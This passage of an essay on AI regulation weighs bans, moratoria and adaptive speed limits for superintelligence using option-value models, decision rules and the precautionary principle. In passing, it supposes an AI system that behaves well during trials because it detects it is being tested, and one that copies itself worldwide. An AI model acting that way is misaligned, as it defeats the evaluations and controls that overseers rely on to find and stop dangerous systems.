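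Fagan and Khan add the risk that a crisis comes before lawmakers act. In their model, the probability of a crisis rises over time. Lawmakers who wait save money for a while and learn more, but if they wait too long, the law comes too late to prevent the damage. They can also act too early and pay for protection against a crisis that never happens. In their example, a town that builds a sea wall too soon may put it in the wrong place or make it too low.

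Fagan and Khan also consider how people respond to the date of a future law. Families who expect a sea wall soon may stay in the area it will protect and repair their houses, which makes the wall more useful. If the wall is too many years away, they have no reason to do so. The best date for the law is therefore earlier than it would be if people's precautions did not depend on it. An AI company that expected strict licensing in two years might likewise start investing in safety tests now. But the comparison is limited, because Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers and citizens want the same thing, whereas a company that expected a ban in two years might hurry to finish its system first.

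A legislature can also pass a law now and keep some flexibility by wording it less precisely. *Real Options Theory for Law Makers* (Obidzinski and Deffains, 2006) treats the precision of a rule as a measure of its flexibility. The FAA's supersonic ban was too precise to allow quiet aircraft. If a law banned AI systems that pose an unacceptable danger, rather than those trained with a certain amount of computing power, regulators could adapt how they applied it as they learned more. But nobody would know in advance exactly what the vaguer law forbade, and much would depend on who interpreted it.

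Lawmakers may learn more by legislating than by waiting. Fagan and Khan note that most writers on the timing of laws treat people's response to a new rule as information for later lawmaking, and often favour temporary or phased-in rules for this reason. For example, a legislature that required safety tests for two years would find out what the tests cost and whether they caught anything, which it could only guess at if it had waited.

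### The argument against passing AI bills

Rinehart (2025) brought the theory of option value into the debate over AI bills with *The Value of Waiting*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets. He thinks it is a mistake to worry about whether government can keep up with AI companies, because new rules written to close the gap may be bad ones. Regulators can act now or wait, he argues, so the value of a new regulation has to include its effect on their freedom to act later. With a new technology, he thinks the best response to a widening gap is often to wait and see where problems arise.

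Rinehart also argues that AI would still be regulated if lawmakers waited. He counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other governance documents relevant to AI, and adds that officials can already use consumer protection law, order product recalls and bring discrimination cases. This is a good reply to someone who wants a new statute for every new product. If an AI system for screening job applicants discriminates, an existing law may cover it, and a hasty state law could make things worse.

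His argument works best when the legislature can withdraw permission and the harm stops when it does. In the two-period example, revocable permission is worth 8, which is 2 more than the one-period ban. But the 8 already includes a 40 percent chance of losing 10 in the first period, and withdrawing permission does not recover that loss. If the legislature took three periods to respond to a harmful system, the expected loss would rise from 4 to 12. If it could not withdraw permission at all, the one-period ban would be better by 2. So option value supports delaying a law only when delay is the reversible choice. It almost certainly is for an AI tool that recommends films, but it may not be for a system that could copy itself to computers around the world.

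Passing a law can also be the reversible choice, because a legislature can give the statute an end date. Rinehart treats a new statute as using up the regulator's option, and he has a point, since the Senate's 60-vote threshold can keep a bad law in place for years. But the same threshold makes it hard to pass a law after waiting. A regulator that already has authority can wait and use it later, while Congress would still need the votes to pass a law.

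There is some reason to think Congress would struggle to pass preventive laws on AI. Gould and Van Loo (2025) argue that its members have incentives to pass too few laws to prevent financial crises. Members care about the next election, while prevention imposes costs now for benefits later. The companies that would bear those costs often organize against the law, and they can easily argue that the future harm is uncertain. Gould and Van Loo acknowledge that Congress sometimes legislates anyway. Regulating AI presents the same problems, and AI's future harms are probably harder to estimate than those of a banking crisis.

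Suppose that, in the example, the legislature withdraws permission for a harmful system only with probability r. Permission is then worth 4 + 4r, which is 8 if the legislature always acts and 4 if it never does. A one-period ban that the legislature always lifts if the system proves safe is worth 6, so it is better than permission whenever r is below one-half. If the legislature is equally likely to correct either mistake, so that q, the probability that it lifts a ban on a safe system, equals r, permission is always better. But companies would lobby to lift a ban on a safe system and to keep permission for a harmful one, so q may well be higher than r. If q is 0.9 and r is 0.3, the ban is worth 5.4 and permission 5.2. The choice between starting with a ban and starting with permission therefore depends on which mistake politicians are more likely to correct, which Rinehart does not consider.

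Rinehart is more candid about another drawback of waiting, which is that a legislature's freedom to act later creates uncertainty for companies. He thinks this helps explain why large technology firms ask for federal rules. McDonald and Siegel's theory applies to those firms too, because a company that doesn't know whether next year's law will forbid its product has a reason to postpone investing in it. A legislature that keeps its options open may therefore slow down safe and useful AI without banning anything.

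Rinehart says little about the most serious dangers. He thinks the federal government, rather than the states, should deal with them, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". But detection can prevent harm only if someone finds the danger before the system is released or while it can still be shut down. Governments would also need people who can detect dangerous systems, and waiting does not provide them. His article is therefore a better argument against detailed state laws on ordinary AI products than against a federal ban on superintelligence.

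### Postponed decisions that are not options

A politician who says "let's wait and see" may not be keeping an option open in any useful sense. Adner and Levinthal (2004), in *What Is Not a Real Option*, make this criticism of companies that call risky projects options. Such a company starts small and promises to invest more only if things go well. Adner and Levinthal argue that this limits the company's losses only if it actually stops when things go badly, which companies find very hard.

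Deciding when to give up an option on a share is easier than deciding when to end a research project. The share has a market price, the option expires on a known date, and the holder can't improve the share by working on it. The results of a research project depend on what the company does. If a new technology fails its tests, its supporters can ask for another year or look for different customers, and nobody can prove that they will never succeed. The managers whose careers depend on the project are also likely to be the most hopeful about it. At one technology firm that Adner and Levinthal spoke to, staff used "death row" to describe projects that the firm had formally decided to end but kept giving more time.

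Adner and Levinthal recommend fixing the limits of a project at the start, with clear criteria for stopping and a strict deadline. They also warn that the people running a project should not be the only ones who decide whether it continues. They acknowledge that a company that ends a project on schedule may throw away an unexpected discovery. A company exploring something open-ended might do better to admit that it is exploring than to claim that it holds an option.

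Whether a government allows or bans a powerful AI system, it can postpone a decision without settling what would count as a reason to make it. Suppose it allows the system and promises to intervene if the system becomes dangerous. After each incident, the developer can say that the next version will fix the problem, and nobody can prove otherwise. If the government instead bans the system until scientists understand it better, supporters of the ban can always ask for more research, and nobody can prove that no danger remains.

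To hold a real option, lawmakers would have to decide in advance what evidence would change the rule, who must examine it and when, and who has the power to act. Congress's routine renewals of the Dickey Amendment suggest that a deadline alone is not enough. Fixed criteria are also risky when nobody knows what future AI will be like. Adner and Levinthal observe that option calculations work much better for what Knight called risk, where people can specify the probabilities, than for what he called uncertainty, where they can't. If a legislature chose a single test in 2026 as the trigger for changing its rule, every system might pass that test by 2030, including unsafe ones.

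## Technologies that cannot be withdrawn once released

A company that runs an AI system on its own servers can switch it off. But if it publishes the system's weights, the numbers set in training that determine how the system behaves, anyone can download a copy, run it and alter it. The company can later take down the download page, but it can't delete the copies on other people's computers. A legislature could outlaw the use of those copies, which would probably stop hospitals and banks from using them, but not a criminal who already has one.

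People can also come to depend on a system that someone could in principle switch off. Suppose a tax office replaces most of its clerks with an AI system and finds out three years later that the system makes serious mistakes. By then the clerks have other jobs. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, give the example of secondary schools, which may be unable to stop using language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm students' learning. Reversing such changes is difficult but possible, whereas nobody can recall published model weights.

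If a system cannot be withdrawn once released, option value seems to favour holding it back, but that depends on how people find out whether the system is dangerous. Economists who have modelled the problem disagree about this, and their recommendations range from delaying release for decades to releasing immediately.

### When evidence comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman imagine an economy in which each sector can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new technology turns out to be disastrous, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back. The more capable the technology has become, the greater the damage.

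Society learns by waiting. Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none is coming, however many sectors use the technology. A sector should adopt it once

gain from using it now > μ × λ × η × loss from being stuck with it.

μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly rate at which it would strike if so, and η is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back. Over time, μ falls and the gain grows. The sectors with the least to lose therefore adopt the technology first, and the others follow, slowly at first and then faster.

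In their numerical example, there is a 20 percent chance that a disaster is coming, and if it is, it takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes's rule, the 20 percent falls to about 8 percent after 20 years without a disaster and 3 percent after 40. If the disaster came, half the sectors using the technology would be unable to abandon it, and the damage would be one to five times their output. The old technology grows by 2 percent a year. If the new one grows by 2.6 percent, its adoption across all sectors should be spread over about 40 years. If it grows by 3.8 percent, adoption should be spread over almost 60.

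In this model, a better technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage, and because a short delay gives up little compared with future gains that are growing quickly. By the model's formula, the first sectors would adopt the faster-growing technology sooner, after about 9 years instead of 18, but the most dangerous sectors would wait longer. This result requires the damage to exceed the benefits. If the damage is small, faster growth is a reason for more adoption.

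In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a permanent ban makes sense only after a disaster has shown that the technology is dangerous. Until then, the technology keeps spreading and eventually reaches every sector. After a disaster, society gives it up for good wherever it still can.

Without regulation, companies adopt a new technology too early because they bear only part of the damage it causes. They may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-made disinformation, for example, could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the government can improve on this with a moratorium that keeps the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until a set date.

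They call their paper a first attempt and advise readers to interpret it cautiously. They got the 20 percent by doubling the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of experts, to allow for lesser disasters, so the 40 and 60 years are illustrations rather than forecasts. The results depend even more on the assumption that people learn at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. They defend this assumption by arguing that people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption.

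### When evidence comes only with use

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In his two-period model, if a system is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the system's share of full use. That chance is 30 percent at 30 percent of full use, and zero if nobody uses the system.

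The case for waiting can reverse when people can learn whether a system is safe only by using it. In the earlier two-period example, someone who gave the system a 0.4 chance of being safe preferred a one-period ban, worth 4, to permission that the legislature could withdraw, worth 2. When learning requires use, the ban is worth 0 and the permission is still worth 2. Even someone who thinks the system is probably unsafe should then allow full use for one period, provided that they do not put the chance of safety too low and can stop the use afterwards.

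Gans finds that a partial release may be the best choice if nobody can reduce the system's use later. In the original example, where the system has a 0.6 chance of being safe, releasing it at 75 percent of full use is worth 4.25, slightly more than the 4 from full release. Society can still withhold the remaining 25 percent if the harm becomes visible.

Economic Policy's plain-language account, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, lists misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. This seems right, because researchers can measure in a laboratory whether a system writes convincing lies, but not what happens to an election when millions of people have it. The claim is less obviously right for pathogens, because specialists can test before release whether a system can help someone make one.

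In an opinion article, *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans accepts that the unintended consequences of AI will probably be difficult to reverse, and recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. His model doesn't quite support small experiments. The best choice in the model is full use or none when adoption is reversible, and 75 percent use in the irreversible example above. Small trials look better if the first few users reveal much more than later ones.

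In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) make this assumption. Under one version of their formula, a trial with 1 percent of the users needed for certainty has a 10 percent chance of producing information. They also assume that developers are more optimistic than the rest of society, and that the regulator can't observe what a developer really believes.

This disagreement makes taxes and liability work badly. A developer that is certain its system is harmless will release it no matter how large the penalty for harm, because it never expects to pay. A tax based on expected harm could correct for this optimism if the regulator knew how optimistic each developer was. But if the tax were lower for pessimists, developers would pretend to be pessimistic.

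Guerreiro and colleagues find that the regulator does better by controlling the number of users directly. If the expected harm is low, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it requires a trial with a limited number of people, then approves the system or orders its withdrawal. They report that when they first presented the paper, many people found it implausible that a company would hold back a product to learn about its risks to society. In April 2026, however, Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos model for roughly this purpose, under the name Project Glasswing.

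In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, the regulator doesn't use a trial when release is irreversible. It permits systems whose expected benefits outweigh their expected harms and forbids the others. They get this result by giving the second period no weight, so nothing learned in a trial could matter. In practice, a trial is often reversible even when full release isn't. A company can let a thousand people use a system on its servers, cut off their access if it does harm, and decide whether to publish the weights only after the trial. A law that required such a trial before publication would preserve most of the trial's value.

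### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model learning by waiting and learning by doing together. In their model, a technology is either good or dangerous for society, and a firm decides in each period how far to scale it up, either by developing it further or by giving it to more people. The firm can never reduce the scale. The available information depends on both scale and time, because some side effects appear only after many people have used a technology for a long time. New evidence can also change how earlier evidence is interpreted.

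The firm's interests differ from society's. Both gain if a good technology grows and lose if a dangerous one does, but the firm may receive more of the gains or suffer less of the harm. The firm also knows at least as much about the technology as the regulator, who can't tell how much more the firm knows or how eager it is to expand the technology's use.

Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the level to which it would scale it if it made the decision itself, using only what it knows. The firm pays no tax below the cap and may not exceed it. The regulator updates the cap for the next period when new evidence arrives. If the news is bad, the cap might not rise, but it can't reverse what has already happened. In an earlier paper, *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024), they recommended a fixed tax on risky research combined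 with a hard quota on experiments.

Their first theorem is that no policy guarantees society a better result than the speed limit, whatever the firm knows and however its interests differ from society's within the limits of the model. The regulator can't guarantee more than it would achieve by controlling the technology itself, because the firm might know nothing extra. The speed limit never does worse than this. If the firm goes as fast as the limit allows, society gets the result the regulator planned. If the firm goes more slowly, it must have a good reason, such as private evidence of danger or the prospect of learning more. Relative to what each gains from success, society loses at least as much from harm as the firm does, so any good reason for the firm to slow down is at least as good a reason for society.

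The second theorem applies when the technology has a finite number of possible levels. In that case, the speed limit is the only policy with this guarantee that the regulator would keep to without binding itself in advance. Other policies can use the same cap and add payments that reward the firm for expanding up to it, but the regulator would later want to remove those payments so that a firm with bad news would stop early.

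This is attractive for AI because an ordinary statute can't stop a later legislature from changing the rule. But Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator's aims and first estimate of the danger stay the same. After an election, a new government might believe AI is much safer than its predecessor thought, and raise the cap without any new evidence.

In an extension of their model, a dangerous technology may become safe as scientists develop safeguards and legislators write better laws. Making it safe may be harder once it is in wide use. Waiting is then worth more, because it gives people time to reduce the danger as well as learn about it.

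### Three periods of a speed limit

Koh and Sanguanmoo give no numerical example, but we can construct one. Suppose a regulator can cap an AI system at 0, 10, 50 or 100 percent of full use, and puts the probability that the system is safe at 0.6. Full use is worth 100 per period if the system is safe and −200 if it is dangerous, and the value of partial use is proportional.

A dangerous system produces an unmistakable warning during a period with probability 0.2 if nobody uses it, 0.5 at 10 percent of full use, and 0.9 at 50 percent or more. A safe system never produces one. To keep the example simple, warnings arrive only at the end of a period. The best speed limit is then:

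| Period | Cap if there has been no warning | Cap after a warning |
|---|---|---|
| One | 10 percent | |
| Two | 50 percent | 10 percent |
| Three | 100 percent | 10 or 50 percent, wherever it stood |

Any use of the system in period one loses money on average, with an expected return at full use of 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 200 = −20. But a release at 10 percent loses only 2 on average and has an even chance of exposing the system if it is dangerous. If no warning appears, the probability that the system is safe rises to 0.75, which justifies 50 percent use. After another period without a warning, it rises to about 0.97. A safe system always reaches full use by period three. The chance that the system is dangerous and still reaches full use is only 2 percent.

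The path that begins with a small start has an expected value of 38, compared with 0 for a permanent ban and −60 for immediate full release. A short moratorium, which forbids the system for the first period and then follows the best path, has an expected value of about 24, so it is better than a permanent ban but worse than a small start.

A firm that bore only a tenth of the harm would want full release immediately, which would be worth 156 to it. The cap prevents this. But if the firm privately discovered during period two that the system was dangerous, it would lose by expanding, so it would stay at 10 percent even though the law allowed 50 percent.

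### Rival states, misread warnings and silent dangers

None of these models includes a rival state. Guerreiro and colleagues analyze only one country, though they call international cooperation essential when AI causes harm across borders. If another government will let its companies publish the weights of a dangerous system whatever we do, a ban at home gives up the system's benefits and prevents little of the harm. This is an argument for an international ban rather than a national one. But if other governments would copy our ban, it would be worth much more than it is in these models.

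A rival can also reduce what a cautious country loses by waiting. If the harm stays mostly in the country that uses the system, as with a bad diagnostic tool, the cautious country can learn from what happens abroad. This favours a temporary ban even when learning requires use, because another country is already using the system.

The regulator in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model interprets its evidence correctly. If the regulator in the three-period example follows the same caps but recognizes only half of the warnings, the expected value falls from 38 to 7.5. If it recognizes fewer than about 40 percent, the value is below zero and a permanent ban would have been better. Real regulators might be bad at recognizing warnings, since warnings about AI are rarely clear and the company selling the system will usually have an innocent explanation.

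Regulators can also mistake harmless errors for warnings. If they treated every embarrassing chatbot mistake as a sign of disaster, the cap would stay low even for a safe system, and the adaptive limit would work much like a permanent ban. False alarms are a reason to start with permission or to make the regulator justify keeping a cap low. They don't strengthen the case for a permanent ban, which would block the safe system too.

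For superintelligence, the most important omission is harm that gives no warning until it is total. A system might behave well in every trial because it cannot yet do anything terrible, or because it can detect that it is being tested. Years without a disaster would then be very weak evidence about the next, more capable system. Koh and Sanguanmoo, in the June 2026 version of their paper, judge the 2023 call for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from them. That record is good evidence about the systems built so far, but weak evidence about a danger that would appear only at a level of capability nobody has reached.

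A regulator can't adapt a limit without new information about the danger. In the three-period example, if neither use nor waiting ever produced a warning, the regulator would set the cap at 0 and have no reason to raise it, which has the same effect as a permanent ban. If laboratory research could eventually show that the system was safe, the right rule would be a conditional ban that kept the cap at 0 only until then. Even dangers that give no warning therefore justify a permanent ban only if nobody could learn about them in any other way.

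The word "robust" can also mislead, because Koh and Sanguanmoo's guarantee covers the worst case only for what the firm knows and wants. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous. A bad initial estimate does limited damage when there is plenty of evidence to correct it, but when there are no signals, the regulator's decision depends entirely on that estimate. In the example, a regulator that put the chance of safety at 0.6 would forbid the system in every period, and one that put it at 0.7 would release it fully on the first day.

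## Choosing when no probabilities can be trusted

If a regulator's decision depends on its first estimate of the danger, that estimate needs to be right, but there may be no way to check it for a technology that nobody has built. The philosopher Jon Elster showed how little such estimates can mean. A political scientist could, if pressed, state the probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would act on the answer. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) takes up this example and asks what officials should do when they can list the possible outcomes but can't say how likely each one is.

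Officials can sometimes decide with only a range of estimates. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and would bring between $150 million and $5 billion in benefits. Officials should adopt it, because even the lowest benefit exceeds the cost. The same reasoning, which he calls break-even analysis, can count against a ban. If some use of AI would cost society $500 million and bring at least $600 million in benefits, officials should leave it legal. But the method fails when the ranges of costs and benefits overlap, as they do for superintelligence, which some people fear will cause extinction and others hope will lead to cures for most diseases.

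Another option is to judge by past experience. Winter and Bullock prefer to start from the fact that new technologies have usually done more good than harm, though they admit that this is almost as rough a guide as the precautionary approach they reject. The economist John Maynard Keynes thought people relied on the present as a guide to the future far more than experience justified, and that such habits were "liable to collapse" when we know very little about what is coming.

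### Three policies in three futures

Decision theorists have proposed rules that need no probabilities. The table compares three policies in three scenarios, using invented scores. If the technology is beneficial, a revisable ban loses half of the benefit because lawmakers lift it late. If the technology is dangerous and there are warning signs, either ban prevents the harm. If it is dangerous and there are no warning signs, lawmakers see nothing wrong and eventually lift the revisable ban, so the disaster is only delayed.

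| | Beneficial | Dangerous, gives warning | Dangerous, gives no warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No rule** | 20 (0) | −15 (15) | −100 (100) |
| **Revisable ban** | 10 (10) | 0 (0) | −90 (90) |
| **Permanent ban** | 0 (20) | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The numbers in brackets are regrets. A policy's regret in a scenario is the gap between its score and the best score any policy achieves there. If the technology turns out to be beneficial, a legislature that banned it permanently scores 0 when it could have scored 20, so its regret is 20.

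Under the maximin rule, a legislature chooses the policy whose worst score is highest. Under minimax regret, it chooses the policy whose largest regret is smallest.

If the legislature considers only the first two scenarios, the worst score is −15 with no rule and 0 with either ban, so the two bans tie under maximin. The revisable ban seems the sensible choice between them, since it is never worse than the permanent one and sometimes better. The revisable ban wins outright under minimax regret, because its largest regret is 10, compared with 15 for no rule and 20 for the permanent ban.

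Adding the scenario of danger without warning makes the worst scores −100, −90 and 0, and the largest regrets 100, 90 and 20. Both decision rules now favour the permanent ban. They would do so whether the new scenario's probability was one in two or one in a billion, because neither rule uses probabilities.

A legislature could instead treat the three scenarios as equally likely because it has no reason to think otherwise. The permanent ban then has the best average, at 0, followed by about −27 for the revisable ban and −32 for no rule. But if the legislature splits the beneficial scenario into six, with separate entries for medicine, energy and so on, having no rule comes out best. Sunstein considers the assumption of equal probabilities arbitrary, and this example supports him. This split doesn't affect the choice under maximin or minimax regret, because repeating a scenario changes neither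 the worst score nor the largest regret.

Minimax regret has a different weakness. Adding a policy that nobody chooses can change the result. In the first two scenarios, it favoured the revisable ban. A government crash programme that scores 60 if the technology is beneficial and −80 if it is dangerous would have a largest regret of 80, so the legislature would reject it. But adding the programme makes a score of 60 available in the beneficial scenario, which raises the largest regret to 40 for no rule and 50 for the revisable ban. The legislature would therefore abandon the ban because someone had proposed a programme that it didn't want.

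The result also depends on how good the beneficial scenario is. With all three scenarios on the list, and a revisable ban that always keeps half the benefit, minimax regret selects the permanent ban if the full benefit is below 90, the revisable ban if it is between 90 and 200, and no rule if it is above 200. Maximin selects the permanent ban in every case, since it compares only the worst outcome of each option.

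### When planning for the worst makes sense

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner imagines a choice between two options. With the first, you either receive $100 or are shot. With the second, you receive either $50 or a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea how likely each outcome is, the second option looks much better, and maximin explains why, since it ranks options by their worst outcomes.

Gardiner built on John Rawls, who thought maximin suited only unusual situations. As Sunstein explains, Rawls required that nobody can reliably estimate the probabilities, that the person choosing cares little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees, and that the other options could lead to outcomes hardly anyone could accept. Gardiner's example works because an extra $50 matters little compared with being shot.

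Supporters of a superintelligence ban can make a good case that we lack reliable probabilities and that extinction is unacceptable. They have a harder time showing that we should care little about the gains from superintelligence. Someone content with the AI we already have might agree, but the parents of a child with an incurable disease probably would not.

Sunstein objects that the argument for maximin risks being trivial. If people could remove an uncertain danger of catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay. In real disputes precautions cost much more, and he thinks eliminating the worst scenarios for AI would also sacrifice extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. He ranks this as the weakest of his four objections to using maximin under uncertainty, but it is a serious problem for the superintelligence ban. The best reply for the ban's supporters is that less capable AI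 could provide most of the gains.

Climate economists face similar uncertainty, and some prefer minimax regret. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), which reviews models that combine the economy and the climate, finds that maximin decisions are often too conservative. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) applies minimax regret to a set of these models. Within each model, the researchers average over uncertain quantities. Because experts have no strong consensus on which model is right, the researchers look for the policy with the smallest maximum regret across the models rather than averaging across them. This approach leads to faster emissions cuts.

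Legislators could treat AI the same way, using probabilities for questions they have evidence on, such as how often a current system makes mistakes, and separate scenarios for the rest. But climate researchers can check their models against more than a century of temperature records, and no comparable records exist for superintelligence.

### Who decides which scenarios count

Whoever writes the list of scenarios has a lot of influence over the decision, because adding one scenario can reverse it. A company that wants to sell the system has a reason to omit the scenario in which danger comes without warning, while a campaigner for a permanent ban has a reason to include only that one.

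Gardiner would consider only credible threats. This is reasonable, since otherwise anyone could defeat any policy by inventing a disaster. But dismissing a scenario as unrealistic means judging that its probability is too low to matter, so people need a rough estimate of probability to apply a rule that was supposed to work without one. The Nordic experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60 to 80 percent would probably not list the same threats as credible as those who called the evidence very weak.

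In *Model Based Policy Analysis under Deep Uncertainty*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, an advocate of these methods concedes that the choice of scenarios can look arbitrary. The advocate also thinks focusing on wildly unrealistic worst cases would be counterproductive, and points to research on how to find the scenarios that matter.

A legislature could ask anyone who proposes a scenario to explain how it would come about and to give evidence for each step that people can already check. In a scenario where danger from AI comes without warning, one such step is that an AI system behaves differently when it detects a test. The absence of disasters so far would be a poor reason to exclude this scenario. The legislature could also publish the scenarios it rejected, with its reasons, so that people could challenge its choices.

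The same standard should apply to catastrophes that AI might prevent. Winter and Bullock point out that powerful AI could stop a nuclear war or a global pandemic, and they doubt that the risks are necessarily larger than the benefits. Suppose a fourth scenario is a pandemic that only the banned technology could stop, with scores of 20 under no rule, −50 under a revisable ban that lawmakers lift too late to save everyone, and −100 under a permanent ban. The worst scores across all four scenarios are then −100 with no rule, −90 under the revisable ban and −100 under the permanent ban, and the largest regrets are 100, 90 and 120, respectively. The revisable ban is again the best option under both decision rules.

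A supporter of the permanent ban could reply that a less capable system would probably be enough to stop the pandemic. That may be true, but Sanders and Casar's broad definition of superintelligence might cover some of these less capable systems too.

Winter and Bullock also argue that research would almost certainly continue in authoritarian states if democracies restricted it. If another country would build the dangerous system anyway, all three policies might score about −100 in the scenario without warning. No policy would then cause regret there, and minimax regret would again favour the revisable ban, as it did with the first two scenarios. Maximin would leave all three tied. A supporter of the permanent ban therefore has to show both that danger without warning belongs on the list and that the ban would prevent it.

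### The precautionary principle

Governments had a principle for acting under uncertainty long before anyone proposed banning superintelligence. The 1992 Rio Declaration on Environment and Development states that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. In the 1998 Wingspread Declaration, a group of scientists, officials and activists went further. They called for precautions against any threat of harm to health or the environment, and for an activity's proponents to bear the burden of proof.

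Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, uses the legal scholar Richard Stewart's classification of precautionary principles. Under the mildest version, uncertainty does not prevent regulation. Others require a margin of safety or the best available technology. Under the strictest version, the government prohibits an activity that might cause substantial harm unless its supporters can show that it presents no appreciable risk.

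Stewart's strictest version of the precautionary principle would ban AI only until it was proved safe. Supporters of a permanent ban on superintelligence therefore need an argument beyond precaution, for example that nobody could ever produce a reliable proof or that politicians would accept a bad one.

Sunstein accepts the milder versions of the principle, which he considers truisms, but attacks the strong one. He defines the strong version as requiring regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The risk needs only some minimal scientific plausibility.

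Sunstein then claims that, in the cases people argue about, every course of action creates a risk of this kind. Doing nothing leaves the original danger in place. Regulating can push people towards more dangerous substitutes, and very expensive rules can themselves harm people's health. He concludes that the principle forbids regulating, doing nothing and everything in between, and so leads "in no direction at all".

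People still feel that the principle guides them, and Sunstein says this is because they look at only some of the risks. They mind losing what they have more than missing an equal gain. They tend to think nature is safe and new technology is not. They also worry more about dangers that come easily to mind, so air travel frightens them more than heat waves do. A legislator who has seen many films about killer robots, but none about patients who died because a cure came late, might make the same mistake about AI.

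The argument is valid, but a defender of precaution can question how many people hold the principle it attacks. The European Commission's version calls for comparing the benefits and costs of acting and of not acting. Winter and Bullock report that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI uses this version. The claim that every course of action carries a forbidden risk also depends on counting small risks. If the principle covered only very large dangers, it might permit some courses of action.

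Sunstein himself later narrowed the principle in this way. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposes that when a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. When catastrophe is possible, he thinks it makes sense to take special precautions against the worst scenarios.

The case for giving something up now to keep an option open supports a revisable ban much better than a permanent one. Justifying a permanent ban requires the argument from catastrophe, along with the claim that no lesser precaution would be enough.

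One objection to the narrowed principle is that bans also cause irreversible losses, such as the deaths of patients who needed a medicine that a regulator held back. Winter and Bullock similarly argue that overregulation kept nuclear power from replacing dirtier energy, and that the resulting air pollution has probably killed hundreds of thousands of people. If irreversible harm is enough to forbid a course of action, the principle seems to forbid both allowing a technology and banning it.

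Defenders can answer that only one of the two losses leaves people able to correct the mistake. A country that wrongly delayed a medicine can still approve it and save future patients, but nobody can correct a mistake that has killed everyone. This is a strong reply when the danger is extinction or a permanent loss of human control. It gives much weaker support to a ban on AI tutors or diagnostic tools, whose worst mistakes would leave plenty of people able to fix them. It also fails if the banned technology was the only thing that could have prevented an extinction.

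They can also count the patients' deaths as a reason against preserving the option. Sunstein's proposal does not require regulators to preserve an option regardless of the harm, so a ban that would lead to very many deaths could be unjustified. Counting the deaths makes the principle more sensible but less useful, because regulators would have to estimate how many lives a technology would save before anyone had built it.

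### Robust decision making, step by step

In 1982, some researchers at RAND who distrusted their colleagues' computer simulations of combat challenged them to predict the Falklands War while the British task force was still at sea. The colleagues declined, saying their models were for insight rather than prediction. Robert Lempert and others at RAND later developed robust decision making, a method that uses models in this way. They look for policies that do reasonably well in a wide range of futures, even if none of these policies is the best in the most likely future.

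First, the people with a stake in the decision set out what they want, which policies they could adopt, what they don't know and how they think one thing affects another. For a superintelligence ban, the unknowns would include when the technology could arrive, whether signs of danger would appear in time, whether legislators would act on a warning and whether other countries would build it anyway.

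Analysts then build a computer model and try each policy in hundreds or thousands of combinations of these unknowns, without having to agree on which combination is most likely. Next, they pick out the futures in which a policy fails and use statistical methods to find what those futures have in common. They might discover that a ten-year ban fails mainly when warnings are rare and legislators let the ban lapse without examining the technology.

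The drafters could fix a weakness like this by requiring evidence of safety before the ban ended, which would make the ban conditional. The analysts would then test the new version in the same futures, look for further weaknesses and show the decision-makers what they would gain and lose by choosing it. A good policy of this kind usually includes signposts, meaning developments that officials should watch for, and a plan for responding if they occur.

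A conditional ban can improve on the original three policies. Suppose it scored 5 for a beneficial technology, because proof of safety came late, and 0 in both dangerous scenarios. Its largest regret would be 15, compared with 20 for the permanent ban, and its worst score would be no lower. However, if the examiners wrongly approved a system whose danger gave no warning, the conditional ban would do about as badly as the revisable policy.

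Robust decision making also reverses the usual order of an argument about policy. People normally try to agree on the probabilities and then choose. Here they start with a policy and ask what would have to be true for it to be a mistake. By the scores in the table, the revisable ban does better than the permanent one on average if

10 × chance of a beneficial technology > 90 × chance of danger without warning.

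Opponents therefore only have to decide whether a beneficial technology is more than nine times as likely as one that is dangerous and gives no warning. They can ignore the probability of danger with warning, because both bans prevent it.

The median respondent in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of extinction or a similar loss of control at 10 percent. That respondent would be exactly on this line if every such catastrophe came without warning and the technology was otherwise beneficial. If half the catastrophes gave warning, the revisable ban would be clearly better. The Chalmers professors would prefer the permanent ban unless they thought nearly all catastrophes would give warning. Other scores would move the line, but people could still see which disagreement mattered.

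*Tactical and Operational Exploratory Modeling for AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, proposes applying robust decision making to AI by generating thousands of scenarios and designing policies that could adapt to almost any of them, instead of preparing in detail for the few that seem most likely. It reports no findings, and the proposal would be hard to carry out. A water agency that uses the method can model its reservoirs fairly well even if it doesn't know how much rain will fall. For a superintelligence ban, analysts would also have to guess how the system would behave, and running a model thousands of times would not correct a mistake built into every run.

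## Permanent bans and the bills against superintelligence

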